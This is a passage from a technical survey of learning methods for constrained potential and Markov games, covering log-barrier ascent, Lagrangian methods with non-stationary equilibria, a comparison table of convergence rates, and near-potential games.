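The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the slack κⱼ − cⱼ(x) approaches zero, which pushes the players away from the boundary. All players then simultaneously step along the gradient of this sum with respect to their own strategies. The steps shorten as the slack shrinks, so the players cannot jointly cross the boundary. Since the added term is the same for everyone, the game still has a potential, and the simultaneous steps increase it.

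A short calculation shows why the method leads to an equilibrium. Suppose no player can improve its modified reward to first order. The barrier then acts like a multiplier λⱼ = η/(κⱼ − cⱼ(x)) on each constraint. Rewards are concave and costs convex in a player's own strategy, so a feasible deviation gains at most

Σⱼ λⱼ(κⱼ − cⱼ(x)),

which is η times the number of constraints. A smaller η therefore gives a more accurate equilibrium.

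In the pq game, players who use the barrier method with η = 0.01 and start at (1/2, 1/2) end near (0.703, 0.703). They earn about 3.08, and each could gain about 0.01 by a feasible deviation. Coordinate ascent from the same start ends at (1, 1/2) or (1/2, 1) with a reward of 3. The barrier method does better here because the players move together and their multipliers are equal, which leads them to the middle of the curve. From a start such as (0.2, 0.2), both methods end at (0, 0).

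Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that the method reaches an ε-equilibrium within about ε⁻³ rounds, compared with about ε⁻² for similar games without coupling constraints. Players need exact gradients and a strictly feasible start. Every feasible point near the boundary must also have a direction back into the interior.

In a simulated routing game, five players each sent traffic along a fixed path through a network, and two links had shared capacities of 2.7 and 7. Every player started with a flow of 1/2. The largest gain from a feasible deviation fell towards zero, and the flows never exceeded either capacity. The method also worked in a two-player game with the non-convex constraint x₁x₂ ≤ 0.15.

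### Equilibria that change over time

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das et al., 2025) uses multipliers without requiring the result to be stationary. The agents solve an unconstrained "Lagrangian game" in which the current multipliers penalize costs. They simulate this solution for a fixed number of steps, update the multipliers according to the costs they observe, and solve the next game. The sequence of solutions, rather than any single one, forms an equilibrium of the constrained game.

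The pq game shows how this can avoid the duality gap. Suppose the players repeat the game forever, and both the reward and the bound of 1/2 apply to long-run averages. If they alternate between (1, 1) and (0, 0), as the multiplier method does once λ reaches 2, the average cost is 1/2 and the average reward is 3.5.

Neither player can gain by deviating alone. When the other player chooses action 2, a player already earns the maximum of 4. When the other chooses action 1, switching to action 2 would lower the reward from 3 to 2. The alternating policies therefore form a constrained Nash equilibrium in which the players earn more than in any stationary one. They coordinate using the common clock, so they don't need a mediator to run a lottery.

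The constraint holds only over the whole sequence, and every second round reaches twice the bound. This may be acceptable for a limit on average energy use, but a single policy taken from the sequence and run forever may be far from feasible.

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* extends the approach to games in which each agent has its own constraints. Each agent has its own multipliers and updates them from its own observations. The policies again converge to a feasible but non-stationary Nash equilibrium.

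| Method | Games | Effort for accuracy ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate ascent | Markov potential games with shared constraints | 2nH/ε rounds, or about ε⁻³ to ε⁻⁵ samples | ε-equilibrium |
| Independent proximal method | Markov potential games with a shared cost | About ε⁻⁴ gradient steps or ε⁻⁷ samples | ε-equilibrium, in expectation when learning from samples |
| Log barrier | One-shot potential games with shared constraints | About ε⁻³ gradient steps | ε-equilibrium, with every step feasible |
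| Lagrangian game | Constrained Markov games | Equilibrium in the limit | Non-stationary equilibrium, feasible over the whole sequence |

### Near-potential games and independent chains

Few real games have an exact potential. Jordan and colleagues mention a relaxation by Guo and coauthors for games without constraints, in which a player's gain from a deviation may differ from the change in the potential by up to α. Under shared constraints too, a feasible profile that maximises this approximate potential is an α-equilibrium, because no feasible deviation can raise the potential, so a player gains at most α by deviating.

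Coordinate ascent still works if ε is larger than 2α. Each switch gains the agent more than ε/2, so it raises the function by more than ε/2 − α, which can happen only finitely often. For smaller ε, this argument fails because an agent could gain while the function falls, so the agents might cycle.

Independent chains, where each player controls only its own state, make two of the steps easier. Alatur and colleagues point out that if the shared cost is a sum of separate costs for each player, the players can find a feasible start without coordinating. With a single constraint, each player minimises its own contribution, and if the total still violates the bound, no feasible policy exists.

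For long-run averages, if the chains satisfy the ergodicity conditions, the game is also equivalent to a one-shot game in which each player chooses its shares of time. So if the players have a common reward or another potential, the log barrier method applies directly to the shares, keeping its ε⁻³ bound and its feasible iterates. The equivalence does not carry over directly to discounted games, because the chance that two players are in particular states at the same time depends on the time step as well as their overall shares.
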